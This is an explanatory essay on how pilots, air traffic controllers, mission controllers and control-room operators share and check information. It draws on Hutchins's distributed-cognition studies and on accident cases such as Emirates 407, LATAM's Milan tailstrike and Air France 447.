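If one pilot slides a bug to the wrong place, the two dials won't match. If the pilot not flying reads 152 from the card but says "one twenty-five", and both pilots set their bugs to 125, the dials will match, but the card will still show the correct speed. Swapping digits is probably the most common slip in this kind of work, according to research that Hutchins cites.

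If the pilot mistakenly opens the booklet at 112,000 pounds, the card and both dials will all show a landing speed of about 123 knots, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. Only the figure on the weight display can expose this common-cause error. The card helps because the weight it applies to is printed on it and it normally stands just below that display. Because the weight and speeds are printed together, a card can't show the right weight with the wrong speeds.

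### Emirates flight 407

On the night of 20 March 2009, the crew of an Emirates Airbus A340 prepared to leave Melbourne for Dubai with 275 people aboard. They used a laptop to calculate their take-off speeds, which depend on the aircraft's weight. The most important of these is the *rotation speed*, at which the pilot raises the nose. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011) reconstructs what the crew did, partly from the cockpit voice recording.

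The aircraft's flight computer had the correct weight, 361.9 tonnes. The first officer meant to add a tonne for late changes and enter 362.9 in the laptop, but typed 262.9. The investigators thought the first officer had most likely hit the 2 instead of the 3 beside it. The laptop gave a rotation speed of 145 knots, instead of the 161 knots it would have given for the right weight. It also gave the wrong flap setting and, because crews normally use no more thrust than the weight requires, too little engine thrust. The first officer copied the results, including the wrong weight, onto the flight plan.

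The airline's procedures contained five checks that should have caught a wrong weight, and another that compared the speeds.

| Check | Sources of the figures | Could it reveal the error? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain reviews the laptop entries | Laptop and flight computer | Yes | The captain began it and was probably distracted |
| The pilots compare the two weights aloud | Laptop and flight computer | Yes | They left it out |
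| The pilots compare the speeds | Two copies of the laptop's results | No | The speeds matched |
| Each pilot silently compares the weights | Flight plan and flight computer | Yes | The recording can't show whether they did it |
| The first officer reads both weights aloud | Flight plan and flight computer | Yes | The first officer read out the wrong one as 362.9 |
| The captain compares the *green dot* speeds | Laptop and flight computer | Yes | The captain accepted a difference of 40 knots |

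The crew had an independent weight throughout, since the flight computer's figure had never passed through the laptop. In five of the six checks, they should have compared it with the laptop's figure. On the MD-80, a pilot can make the corresponding comparison by glancing from the card to the display above it. The A340 pilots had to find numbers on a laptop, a screen and a sheet of paper, and the first officer had put the laptop away before the last two checks.

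During the fifth check, the first officer read 361.9 from the flight computer and turned to the flight plan, where the weight was written as 262.9. The first officer knew what the weight should be and took the first 2 for a copying error. After saying "326.9", then "362.9", the first officer added a tail to the 2 to make it a 3. This corrected the weight on the paper but not the speeds, which were separate handwritten numbers, and it removed the evidence that the speeds were wrong.

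Green dot is the speed at which an aircraft with its flaps and wheels up gets the most lift for its drag. It depends only on weight and altitude, so it is a good check on the weight. The flight computer gave 265 knots and the laptop 225, and the procedure allowed a difference of two knots. The square-root rule accounts for almost all of that gap, since 225 × √(362.9 ÷ 262.9) is about 264. The captain hesitated and said "yes". The flight plan had no space for the laptop's figure, so captains wrote it wherever they liked, and this one may have been relying on memory. Both numbers ended in 5, and the ATSB suggests that the captain was looking for a small difference in the last digit.

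Moving work to an earlier time helps only if people can concentrate then. This crew did the calculation before departure, but the first officer worked through it in 26 seconds while ground engineers and another pilot chatted in the cockpit. The captain checked it while the first officer was dealing with air traffic control. The airline banned unnecessary conversation only from the start of taxiing. The flight was ahead of schedule, so time pressure doesn't explain the missed checks.

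Experience didn't help the pilots spot the error either. In the previous two months, the crew had flown different kinds of Airbus at take-off weights from about 150 to 370 tonnes, and they told investigators that the figures had become "just numbers". They had no display of how fast the aircraft should be accelerating. All four pilots aboard thought the take-off felt normal for a heavy A340.

When the first officer pulled the nose up, the tail struck the runway. The captain ordered full thrust, and the aircraft left the ground beyond the end of the runway, hitting a light and several antennas. According to the ATSB's *Preliminary report* (2009), the crew found the weight error while preparing to land, and nobody reported an injury.

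Hutchins was describing another aircraft and another phase of flight, and he acknowledged that crews sometimes miss these items. The accident supports his view that the arrangement of the figures matters as much as the pilots' ability to remember them. It also shows that the number of copies and checks is a poor measure of safety. The ATSB cites an observational study of airline crews in which defences such as checklists caught only 0.8 per cent of errors. The bureau also found that serious events with wrong take-off figures had happened at least once a year over two decades. In one, a cargo jet crashed at Halifax, Canada, in 2004, killing all seven crew. *How a cockpit calculates its speeds* later applied Hutchins's approach to take-off, using flight observations, interviews and 22 failures, and likewise treats the calculation as vulnerable to error.

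### When the computer sets the marks

In 2000, pilots still had to move the speed marker themselves. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Pilot Traps in the Cockpit* (2000) argued that it should move automatically whenever the crew changed the flaps. In current airliners, a screen has generally replaced the dial, and a computer displays the manoeuvring speeds beside a moving scale and updates them. Pilots no longer have to find a card, read out the manoeuvring speeds or slide markers to them, so they can't make mistakes in those steps. But they also handle the numbers less, so they have fewer chances to notice one that looks wrong. Slides on a NASA training site show pilots entering the aircraft's weight without fuel, which the flight computer uses to calculate the total weight. A mistake in that entry can therefore affect every speed that depends on it.

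Many crews still do their take-off calculations on a laptop or tablet and type the results into the flight computer. After the Melbourne accident, Emirates provided a second laptop for each aircraft that lacked one and required each pilot to do the calculation separately. It also gave the green dot speed its own space on the flight plan. Airbus developed software that compares the speeds the pilots enter with limits based on the aircraft's weight and displays a warning if the speeds are outside those limits. The warning appeared in a simulation that used the figures from flight 407.

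Two pilots can calculate takeoff speeds on separate devices and still make the same error if they both enter the same wrong weight. This happened on 9 July 2024 to the crew of a LATAM Boeing 777 leaving Milan for São Paulo. Italian investigators published their findings in ANSV's *Accident Boeing B777-300ER, registration marks PT-MUG* (2026). According to FlightGlobal, the training captain subtracted the taxi fuel in his head, arrived at 228.8 tonnes instead of 328.4, and said the result aloud. Both pilots typed it in. Their speeds, flap settings and engine settings matched, and nobody compared them with the flight computer or the final load sheet. The pilots began to raise the nose about 30 knots too early, and the tail hit the runway. A third captain, who was not at the controls, called for full thrust, and the aircraft climbed away with all 398 people unhurt.

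The flight computer had the right weight. It calculated that an aircraft that heavy couldn't take off on the available runway with the flap and engine settings the pilots had entered, so it displayed "V-speeds unavailable", without mentioning the weight. All three pilots saw the message before take-off and asked why the speeds were missing, but none of them could explain it.

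## How do pilots keep track of what the others know?

The LATAM pilots shared a wrong weight because one of them had said it aloud. More often, overhearing one another helps a crew. Hutchins and Tove Klausen examined how in *Distributed Cognition in an Airline Cockpit* (1996), which analyses about 90 seconds of a flight simulator recording. A captain, a first officer and a second officer, who had met only that day, were flying a Boeing 727. They were climbing towards 23,000 feet, the highest altitude they had permission for, and wanted to go higher.

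### Ninety seconds of a climb

The captain, who was handling the radio, asked the controller for a higher altitude. As the controller began to answer, the first officer reached for the *altitude alerter*, which warns the crew when the aircraft nears or leaves the permitted altitude they have set on it. The controller had not yet mentioned an altitude, but the first officer apparently expected one, since that is the usual answer to such a request. Instead, the controller told the crew to contact another controller on a different frequency, and the first officer drew back from the alerter.

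The captain was now responsible for acknowledging the instruction but said nothing and, after a couple of seconds, looked at the first officer. "Thirty two eight," said the first officer. The captain confirmed the frequency, tuned the radio and repeated the request to the new controller, who cleared the flight to 33,000 feet and asked the crew to expedite the climb. This time, when the first officer reached for the alerter, there was an altitude to set. The captain read the altitude back, then told the first officer that the last part of the message had been unclear. The first officer replied, "expedite your climb".

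A look was enough the first time because both pilots already knew almost everything they needed to. They knew that the captain had to answer the controller, that the answer had to contain a frequency, and that the first officer had heard the same message. Hutchins and Klausen call this *intersubjective understanding*, meaning that each pilot knows what should happen next and knows that the other knows it too. In a later report for NASA, *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, Hutchins explains that this is how a missing reply can become "a very meaningful event". Someone who didn't know it was the captain's turn to speak would have noticed only a pause.

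The second time, the captain had to ask. The captain had already answered the controller, so the first officer had no obvious sign that anything was missing.

The crew could do all this on their first day together because airlines train pilots in standard roles and procedures. A first officer can predict what a captain will need without knowing anything about that captain. The pilots may also have learned some of each other's habits earlier in the day, which a 90-second excerpt wouldn't show.

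### One frequency in several forms

Hutchins and Klausen follow the path, or *trajectory*, of each piece of information through the cockpit. For example, the radio frequency changed form several times between the first controller and the captain's radio.

| Form | Medium | Who could notice a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "One thirty two point eight" | The controller's voice on the radio | Anyone listening who knew the right frequency |
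| Whatever the first officer remembered | The first officer's memory | Only the first officer |
| "Thirty two eight" | Speech in the cockpit | Anyone in the cockpit who had heard the controller |
| The frequency again, with the flight's call sign | The captain's voice on the radio | The controller and the rest of the crew |
| 132.80 | The setting of the radio | Either pilot, by looking at it |

The first officer's version leaves out the first digit and the decimal point. Airliners talk to controllers on frequencies between 118 and 137 megahertz, which all begin with 1, so a pilot can fill in both without thinking. The short form would puzzle a passenger, who doesn't know the range.

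The first officer could help because he or she had also been listening. If only the captain had been listening, the crew would have had to ask the controller to repeat the message. In the NASA report, Hutchins recommends that both pilots listen to the controller's frequency whenever they can, so that the crew still has the instruction if one of them misses it. This takes attention, and it doesn't help when static or another transmission covers the same word for everyone.

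A pilot's repetition of a controller's instruction is called a *read-back*. The controller compares it with the instruction and corrects any difference. If a controller says "one thirty two point eight" and hears "one thirty two point six", the controller can catch the mistake before the crew tunes the radio. But if the controller gives the wrong frequency, the pilot will usually repeat that same frequency, and the crew will discover the error only when they can't reach the right controller on it.

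The second read-back in the excerpt was incomplete. The captain repeated the altitude but not the request to hurry, and the controller didn't challenge it. The controller may have missed the omission or thought only the altitude mattered, but either way had no evidence that the crew knew they had to climb quickly. The crew did know, because the check inside the cockpit worked. The captain admitted to having missed something, and the first officer had heard it.

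### What the recording can show

Hutchins and Klausen transcribed the recording, described each action, and only then interpreted them. Their interpretations relied on their knowledge of airline procedures. Without it, they could have described the first officer's hand moving towards a knob, but not recognized that the first officer was reaching for the alerter.

Some of these interpretations have better evidence than others. The first officer might reach for the alerter out of habit whenever someone asks for a new altitude, without consciously expecting anything. But pulling the hand back when the controller gave a different instruction shows that the first officer was following the message and knew what it meant for the alerter. The captain's look is harder to interpret, because people look at colleagues for many reasons. The best evidence that it was a request is that the first officer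 answered it with a frequency, which the captain then used.

The excerpt can't show how often such exchanges fail. In another crew, the first officer might misread the look, or might not have been listening either, and the 90 seconds would go differently. These pilots also knew researchers were recording them and may have paid closer attention than usual.

### Controls that hide what a pilot is doing

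The first officer could see where the captain was looking, and the captain could see the first officer's hand. Hutchins and Klausen warned that newer cockpits were taking away some of this mutual access.

The first is the side-stick, a small control stick beside each pilot's outer hand. In older airliners, each pilot has a large control column, and a mechanical linkage makes the two columns move together, so when one pilot pulls back, the other sees and feels it. Airbus introduced side-sticks to airliners with the A320 in 1988 and did not link them, so one pilot can pull fully back while the other's stick stays still.

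The second example is the flight computer. Each pilot has a separate keyboard and small screen for it, which the other can't easily see. In a 1989 study that Hutchins cites, captains complained that this made it hard to supervise first officers. Airlines now require pilots to announce every change they make on the keyboard. Hutchins wonders how many problems of this kind come from designers who thought about "the pilot" rather than the crew.

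When both pilots can see and reach a control, each can see what the other does with it, as the navigators could with their chart. Pilots can also hear each other's actions. In the 727, a wheel spun noisily whenever a pilot adjusted the *trim*, which holds the nose at a chosen angle, so the other pilot knew about the adjustment without looking.

Procedures can restore some of the access that a layout removes. In the late 1980s, one airline began requiring the pilot who sets a new altitude to announce it and keep pointing at the display until the other pilot has read the number aloud. Hutchins counts eight opportunities to detect an error in this procedure, compared with four in the usual one. None of the eight would reveal a common-cause error, such as an altitude that both pilots had misheard, but the procedure makes it much harder for one pilot to set an altitude without the other noticing.

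Uehara and Niedermeier explain in *Influence of Coupled Sidesticks on the Pilot Monitoring's Awareness During Flare* that Airbus left the sticks unlinked because a mechanical link would have allowed a single failure to jam both. A linked design would therefore have needed another device to separate the sticks, and the link would have added friction and looseness. Side-sticks themselves are lighter and easier to maintain than columns, and they leave a clear view of the instruments.

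The way these aircraft fly also weakens the case for linking the sticks. In an A320 or A330, a pilot can pull the stick back briefly and let go, and the computers will hold roughly the new flight path. A linked stick would show the other pilot the pull, but it would then return to the centre while the nose stayed up, so the monitoring pilot would still have to watch the instruments.

### Air France 447

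On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard. French investigators reconstructed the sequence from the flight recorders.

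| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Pilot flying | Pilot monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| First seconds | Took control and pulled the nose up | Acknowledged the change of control |
| 11 seconds | Still raising the nose | Announced the loss of the speeds, then read out warning messages |
| About 20 seconds | Lowered the nose a little, but kept climbing | Noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent |
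| 46 seconds | Selected full thrust and pulled the nose up again as the stall warning sounded | Was calling the captain back |
| 1 minute 32 seconds | Took control back almost at once, without saying so | Briefly took control |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | Still had control | Told the returning captain that they had lost control and did not understand why |
| About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Moved the stick at the same time as the other pilot | Moved the stick at the same time as the other pilot |

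The wings had stalled because the nose was too high for the speed. The pilots needed to push the nose down and keep it down, but nobody in the cockpit ever identified the stall.

The investigators observed that one pilot can't easily see what the other does with a side-stick, and that darkness and cloud made it harder to judge the aircraft's attitude by other means. A stall warning sounded briefly within seconds of the disconnection, and the pilot monitoring asked, "What is that?" The investigators think this pilot may have dismissed the warning partly because they didn't know how hard the other was pulling. A stick that moved with the other pilot's would have shown this.

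A linked stick might have helped again half a minute later. When the pilot monitoring asked for a descent, the pilot flying agreed and lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The investigators thought that the pilot monitoring probably took this as a sign that the problem was under control and went back to diagnosing the fault. Someone with a hand on a linked stick could have felt the pilot flying start to pull back again.

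These arguments make the unlinked sticks a plausible contributor to the accident, but not a sufficient explanation. The instruments showed the climb to both pilots, and the pilot monitoring noticed it after about 20 seconds without any cue from his stick. From then on, the crew's main difficulty was understanding what was happening. Even with linked sticks, a pilot who doesn't know that the aircraft has stalled may feel a colleague pulling the nose up and see nothing wrong. Four months earlier, near Buffalo, New York, the captain of Colgan Air flight 3407 had responded to a stall warning by pulling back on a control column that was linked to the first officer's. The first officer didn't stop him, and the crash killed 50 people. The French investigators' list of factors behind the Air France accident covers training, the warnings and the way the two pilots shared the work, but doesn't mention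 the sticks.

The co-pilots had also lost some of the shared expectations that the 727 crew relied on. Neither ever told the other what he was trying to do with the aircraft. The captain had left without saying clearly, in front of both, who was in charge. By implication it was the pilot flying, who had 807 hours on the type, while the pilot monitoring had 4,479. Leadership soon passed to the more experienced man without either of them saying so. When the captain came back, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. To understand why, he needed to ask his colleagues what they had done, but there was hardly time.

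### Linking the sticks again

Engineers can now link two side-sticks electronically, using motors inside each *active* stick to move it to match the other. *A review of active inceptor systems technology* (Qi, Whidborne and Lu, 2026) reports that the Gulfstream G500 and G600 business jets, first certified in 2018, were the first civil aircraft with active sticks. It attributes the slow adoption to cautious cockpit design, the difficulty of certification and the price.

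Pilots had reported the loss 20 years before those jets were certified. For *A comparative survey of the utility of cross-cockpit linkages*, Field and Harris questioned 157 airline pilots, whose answers suggested that removing the linkage may have made cockpit communication worse. To test a replacement, Fonseca Uehara and Niedermeier (2013) based a simulator scenario on a 2009 stall in cruise flight. They concluded in *Limited evaluation of the influence of coupled sidesticks* that a coupled stick can improve the monitoring pilot's awareness, but only four pilots took part, too few to show how large the benefit is.

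The two researchers then ran a landing test with 12 pilots. Each pilot monitored five recorded landings, some of them deliberately bad, twice: once with a stick that copied the recorded pilot's movements and once with a stick that didn't. All 12 rated the moving stick at least "useful" for perceiving the other pilot's inputs, and nine rated it higher. These ratings were opinions. The researchers had also told the pilots to rest a hand on the stick, and a monitoring pilot with both hands elsewhere wouldn't feel it move.

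Wolfert (2024), in *The Effects of Haptic Feedback on a Pilot Monitoring's Performance*, had twenty airline pilots monitor a colleague in an A320 simulator and intervene when something went wrong. When the colleague failed to raise the nose before touchdown, the monitoring pilots prevented a hard landing in 90 per cent of cases with linked sticks and 10 per cent with unlinked sticks. When the colleague raised the nose too far on take-off, they kept the tail off the runway in 70 per cent of cases with linked sticks and 20 per cent with unlinked sticks.

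Those differences are very large, and they come from situations in which a linked stick should help most. The monitoring pilot has a second or two to react, knows exactly how the other pilot should be moving the stick, and can feel that it isn't moving that way. The results are good evidence about landings and take-offs, but much weaker evidence about a long, confusing emergency like the one over the Atlantic, in which nobody aboard worked out which way the stick should move.

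Wolfert also compared accident reports from 72 national investigating bodies. Jets with unlinked sticks made 31 per cent of all jet flights over ten years, but had 47.5 per cent of the 40 hard landings and 41.8 per cent of the 129 tail strikes that qualified for the study. Per flight, they had about twice as many hard landings as other jets and 1.6 times as many tail strikes. The aircraft also differ in other ways, such as length and tail clearance, and Wolfert leaves the cause of the higher rates open.

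Active sticks bring a new risk, because engineers can also program them to push back when the aircraft nears a limit. Qi and colleagues warn that forces based on faulty sensors could mislead the crew, and recommend that pilots be able to turn them off. On Air France 447, false airspeed readings would have affected a stick that calculated its resistance from airspeed, but not one that only copied the other pilot's movements.

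### Automation that does not report its own difficulty

In a modern cockpit, the autopilot often flies the plane while both pilots monitor it. Van den Eijkel (2025) notes that automation has reduced pilots' workload and improved safety, but that a growing proportion of accidents involve how crews interact with it. That proportion can grow without an increase in accidents, since other causes may have become rarer.

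The A330's computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent and had rejected them. The pilots needed that diagnosis because the airline had a procedure for unreliable speeds. But the warning screen showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the automatic throttle and a change in the way the controls worked, and no message identified the speeds as the cause. The pilots recognised that the speeds were wrong, but never connected this with the procedure. A human colleague handing over the controls could have told them the reason.

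Other signals were confusing. An alert for leaving the selected altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, and may have helped to drown it out. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the readings it depended on as invalid. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose back up, and the warning stopped.

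Hutchins had described a milder form of this problem ten years earlier. A Boeing autopilot can control a descent in several *modes*, and the display shows the current mode as a short code. Suppose the pilots add thrust to descend faster. If the autopilot is holding a fixed path, the aircraft flies down the same slope at a higher speed and loses height sooner. If the autopilot is holding a fixed speed, it raises the nose to keep the aircraft from accelerating, so the descent slows. The pilots have to work out from the code which will happen.

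He contrasts this with a display that gives both pilots the answer. Suppose an aircraft has to lose 8,000 feet before it reaches a point 20 miles ahead. At 300 knots it covers five miles a minute, so it has four minutes and must descend at 2,000 feet a minute. Pilots of older aircraft did this calculation in their heads, so the other pilot could not check it. On newer Boeings, a green arc on each pilot's map shows where the aircraft will reach the selected altitude. One pilot adjusts the descent until the arc falls just short of the point, and the other can see at a glance whether it has worked.

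Hutchins suggested a distinctive sound for each change of autopilot mode. He also built a prototype display in which a symbol's position and colour showed what the autopilot was meant to do and who had set its target. The prototype ran in a NASA simulator, but his report does not compare crews who had it with crews who did not.

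## How do control rooms keep their staff coordinated?

Like the pilots of the 727, control-room staff often sit close enough to see each other's hands. But the trains, spacecraft or aircraft they look after are out of sight, and one fault can give several people urgent work at once. Around 1990, researchers began recording how such staff coordinate their work, and found that they did much of this without directly asking or telling one another anything.

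### Talk meant to be overheard

On London's Bakerloo line, a controller tried to keep the trains evenly spaced and close to a paper timetable. An information assistant at the same desk made announcements to passengers and spoke to station staff. Each had screens showing the platforms, and both faced a large diagram of the line, with lights showing where the trains were. Heath and Luff (1992) wanted to know how people cooperate around such equipment, because many computer systems meant to help groups had failed, possibly for ignoring ordinary working habits. For *Collaboration and control*, they watched and interviewed the staff and made audio and video recordings.

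If someone finds a suspicious package at a station, the control room may have to clear the station and the trains, close part of the line and reschedule everything else. Heath, Knoblauch and Luff (2000), in *Technology and social interaction*, point out that nobody then has time to explain what they are doing, though their colleagues need to know. So the controller, when radioing a driver, says certain words in a way that lets the others pick them up. The controller also talks through changes to the timetable out loud while making them, a task the staff call "reformation".

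A controller might mutter that a train will turn round at Queen's Park instead of going on to Harrow. An assistant who knows the timetable can tell, as a visitor could not, that passengers for the last few stations will need another train, and can announce this before anyone asks.

The staff also watched for each other's oversights. AcaWiki's *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, a summary of an earlier paper on the same control room, describes a controller who was on the phone and had not reacted to trouble on the line. The assistant glanced quickly back and forth between the line diagram and a monitor, trying to draw the controller's attention. The glances didn't interrupt the call and left the decision to the controller, whose job it was, but they were easy to miss, which is a serious weakness if the trouble is urgent.

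Such cues make sense only to people who have followed the day's events. Someone who arrives at noon doesn't know which trains the controller has already moved, and may not understand why a glance at one part of the diagram matters. The assistant can also follow the glance only because they share the same diagram. Heath and Luff therefore warned against giving everyone a separate display. They suggested an electronic timetable that the controller could write on with a pen, so that changes would immediately reach everyone who used it.

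The recordings are good evidence that staff relied on overhearing, because they show one person acting on something said to somebody else. They can't show how much time overhearing saved or how often a colleague missed the hint. The habit also exists outside the Underground. *Configuring Awareness* (Heath, Svensson and colleagues, 2002) gives examples from several workplaces of people adjusting what they do so that others will notice it without being interrupted.

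### Four conversations at once

During space shuttle flights, about 16 controllers sat in the front room of NASA's mission control in Houston, each responsible for one part of the shuttle, such as its electrical system. They reported to a flight director, and each had specialists in a back room. They all wore headsets connected to *voice loops*, audio channels on which everyone listening could hear everyone who spoke.

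In *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods draw on more than 130 hours of observation at four kinds of console, covering parts of four missions and 27 simulations. They also interviewed controllers during quiet periods. Controllers could listen to any voice loop but had permission to speak on only a few.

| Loop | Who spoke | Who usually listened | What they discussed |
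|---|---|---|---|
| Flight Director | The flight director and the front-room controllers | Every controller | Short reports and recommendations |
| Air-to-Ground | The astronauts and one controller | Every controller | Instructions and replies |
| Front-to-Back | One front-room controller and that controller's specialists | That team, and others when they had a reason | Detailed readings and possible causes |
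| Conference | Controllers whose systems affected each other | The same controllers | Problems they had in common |

The shuttle mission STS-76 used 164 voice loops. Each controller normally monitored at least four at once, with the most important ones turned up, and listened for anything unexpected rather than following every word. In one simulation, the mechanical systems controller saw her readings change abruptly. While discussing them with her back-room staff, she overheard the electrical controller tell the flight director that a power supply had failed, which explained the change.

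During the launch of STS-76, a specialist in a back room noticed that the shuttle was losing hydraulic fluid. The specialist and the front-room mechanical controller each estimated the leak, compared figures and agreed on 0.3 to 0.6 per cent a minute, below the 1 per cent at which they would have had to abandon the ascent. The mechanical controller told the flight director about the leak on the main loop, and the controller in charge of the booster engines waited for them to finish before reporting that the engines had performed normally.

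Many of the other controllers then began listening to the mechanical team's loop. The team was considering whether to cut the mission from seven days to three, and the flight director would soon ask each controller how a shorter mission would affect their system. Those who had listened in had already begun working out an answer. The mechanical controller didn't have to brief them, so their preparation added no work for that team.

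Eavesdropping also helped people decide when to speak. Before calling a colleague, a controller listened to that colleague's loop to find out how busy they were. If the call still came at a bad time, the colleague could answer "Standby". The flight director sat beside the controller who talked to the astronauts, but the two mostly spoke to each other over the loop so that their colleagues could hear.

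Patterson and colleagues stress that the controllers shared conclusions more than readings. If the controllers could have looked at each other's screens, they would have seen fluid quantities and pressures but would have had to diagnose the leak themselves. Hearing "hydraulic leak" saved them that work, but it also made them depend on the mechanical team's diagnosis. If that diagnosis had been wrong, 15 other people could have prepared for the wrong problem. The specialist and the controller reduced this risk somewhat by each making an estimate before they compared figures.

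### Alarms that operators reset

Much of the difficulty in monitoring a nuclear power plant comes from meaningless signals. In *'FINISHING THE INTERFACE DESIGN'*, Roth describes a study by Mumaw, Roth and others of operators at two Canadian plants. One control room had older dials and hard-wired instruments, and the other had somewhat more computer equipment. The researchers watched and interviewed the operators during normal running, when many people had assumed the job was to stay alert until something happened.

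The operators spent most of their time solving problems. They had to decide which changes on the panels mattered, and the panels did not make this easy. *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant*, a later account of this research, reports that the difficulties and the operators' ways of coping were very similar at both plants, despite the different equipment. Roth uses the term "finishing the design" for how the operators got rid of meaningless changes, made important ones stand out and produced information the designers had never planned to give them.

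One method operators used was to change the level at which an alarm sounded. Suppose a tank's alarm normally goes off at 90 per cent full, and an operator wants to stop filling it at 60. With the alarm set to 58, the operator can do something else and come back when it sounds. Like a pilot's speed bug, the setting stores a number until someone needs it. The alarm can also be heard across the room, so it can prompt a colleague if the operator is busy.

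Operators also cleared or disabled alarms that kept sounding needlessly. This made real warnings easier to hear, but a disabled alarm looks the same to the next shift as one that hasn't been triggered. The captain of the *McCain* made a similar trade-off when he chose backup steering to avoid false alerts. Operators who rely on such adjustments need a way to show which ones are still in effect, such as a tag on the panel or a line in the log.

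### A strip of paper for every aircraft

Air traffic controllers in the 1990s kept track of each flight on a narrow strip of printed paper in a holder. In *Is Paper Safer?*, Mackay reports on four months with a team of ten qualified controllers and five students at Athis-Mons, near Paris. The centre there handled traffic over about a fifth of France. Mackay and her colleagues followed the team's shifts, including nights and weekends. They took detailed notes on over 100 hours of work and filmed almost 50 of them.

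Two or three people usually worked at each position. The *radar controller* spoke to the pilots of up to 20 aircraft, and the *planning controller* dealt with incoming flights and neighbouring centres. A few minutes before each aircraft arrived, a machine printed a strip showing the aircraft's route, height and expected times. One of the controllers put the strip on a board between them, where it came to convey much more than the printed text.

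| What a controller did with a strip | What it meant |
|---|---|
| Put it beside another strip | These two aircraft may come too close |
| Slid it out of line with the others | This one needs attention |
| Underlined a new height | The pilot has agreed to it; this is the legal record |
| Circled the destination | This aircraft will soon descend to land |
| Drew a V over a point on the route | The pilot may fly straight there |
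| Picked it up when the team divided the traffic | This aircraft is now my responsibility |

The planning controller could also choose how strongly to interrupt. A new strip that didn't matter yet stayed on the planner's side of the desk. If it would matter soon, the planner moved it to the edge of the radar controller's view. If it was urgent, the planner leaned into the radar controller's space and laid it on top of the other strips, which signalled that it couldn't wait. The radar controller could look at the strip at once or finish talking to a pilot first. A spoken warning would have interrupted that conversation even if the matter wasn't urgent.

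Handling the strips also helped the person doing it. Taking a strip from the printer and finding a place for it made the controller register that another aircraft was coming. Controllers who took over a position usually touched each strip and rearranged some. They rarely took more than a minute to start directing traffic, and the person they had relieved stayed nearby for about five minutes in case of trouble.

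Researchers disagree about how air traffic affects the amount controllers write. Mackay cites a 1995 study in which controllers talked less and wrote more as traffic increased. She reports that controllers at Athis-Mons wrote most in moderate traffic and kept both talk and writing to a minimum when the work became difficult, though they kept touching the strips. If Mackay is right, the written record is least complete when a newcomer would most need it, and the team depends more on people who have been watching.

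### The price of working in the open

In all four places, people did work they had to do anyway, and colleagues learned from it without asking. The assistant learned from a radio call, and when the radar controller moved a strip, the planner could tell what the controller was thinking about. In Hutchins's terms, this widened each person's horizon of observation. Colleagues who wanted the information had to pick it out themselves, so the worker did little or nothing extra.

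That effort can be large. Suppose mission control had put its 16 front-room controllers on a single loop and each spoke for two minutes an hour. Everyone would hear 30 minutes of other people's talk, but if each message mattered to two colleagues, only about four of those minutes would be relevant to any one listener. Controllers would also have to take turns, so an urgent message might have to wait. Separate loops let people choose what to hear, but someone has to decide who belongs on which loop before an emergency, because nobody will have time once it starts. Overhearing an opinion too early can also do harm, as it did in Hutchins's simulation.

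Listening to colleagues while doing something else takes practice. Controllers at Athis-Mons sometimes broke off mid-sentence to help at a nearby desk, then came back as much as half an hour later and finished the sentence. They told Mackay that they chatted near the working positions partly to maintain this skill. A visiting American pilot thought they had nothing to do. The room became quieter at the busiest times, and a manager who banned the chatter as noise would have removed some of the signs that controllers used to judge how things were going.

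People who were absent missed what the others had overheard. In *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, Patterson and Woods observed 16 handovers during STS-76 and found that omissions from an update could leave the incoming controller unprepared. The updates depended greatly on what controllers already knew. NASA was considering having some controllers on call instead of at their consoles, which would have given them more to catch up on.

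Mission controllers lost less by being out of the room if they could still listen. Those who were not working on STS-76 could have watched their colleagues from the observation deck during the launch, but they chose to follow it over the voice loops in an empty room because they said they learned more that way. On the Underground, someone listening from another building would have missed a colleague's glance at the line diagram. A team therefore loses less by separating if its members inform one another mainly by voice than if they rely on seeing what others look at and touch.

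### Taking away the paper

When a controller crosses out one height on a paper strip and writes another, the computer still has the old one unless somebody also types in the change. Without that entry, a program that checks for possible collisions may use an outdated flight plan. Engineers wanted controllers to enter every change, and many regarded the paper as a relic. Mackay quotes a 1995 paper which argued that removing the strips would free controllers from chores that did not improve their performance.

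Controllers objected to entering data that didn't help them direct traffic, and they had the power to refuse. Mackay writes, "computers do not go to jail, controllers do". Their caution may have come only from attachment to a familiar tool, and cases where managers had tried to remove it can help test that explanation.

Mackay went to the centre in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, because people said it had abandoned paper strips, but it had done so only in the simplest areas. A screen showed electronic strips, but over two days she saw only one person use them, a student taking a qualifying test. The others said the electronic strips sorted themselves, "making them useless". Every controller had a pad of paper made from the backs of old strips.

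| Function | Paper strips at Athis-Mons | Electronic strips at Maastricht |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the flight's details | Print on the strip | Text on the radar screen and a second screen |
| Showing which flights belong together | The controller arranges the strips | The software arranges them |
| Recording a plan or reminder | Standard marks on the strip | Handwriting on a personal pad |
| Telling the computer about a change | A separate entry on a touch screen | An entry on a touch-sensitive device |

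The electronic strips kept the printed information but lost what controllers had conveyed by arranging the paper ones. When two paper strips lay side by side, both controllers could see that somebody had noticed a possible conflict. Once a program placed the strips, their positions showed only how it sorted them. Controllers still wrote notes, but on pads that a colleague might not be able to see or interpret. One controller said she didn't always reread her notes, and that writing helped her remember what she had decided. A pad would serve that purpose as well as a strip, but it wouldn't inform anyone else.

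At the Amsterdam approach centre, Mackay's host said that controllers never wrote on strips any more and let her take about 50 used ones. Roughly 80 per cent had writing on them. Controllers there also kept notes on their desks and stuck others to the radar screens. The people planning the new system evidently didn't know how much writing it would have to replace.

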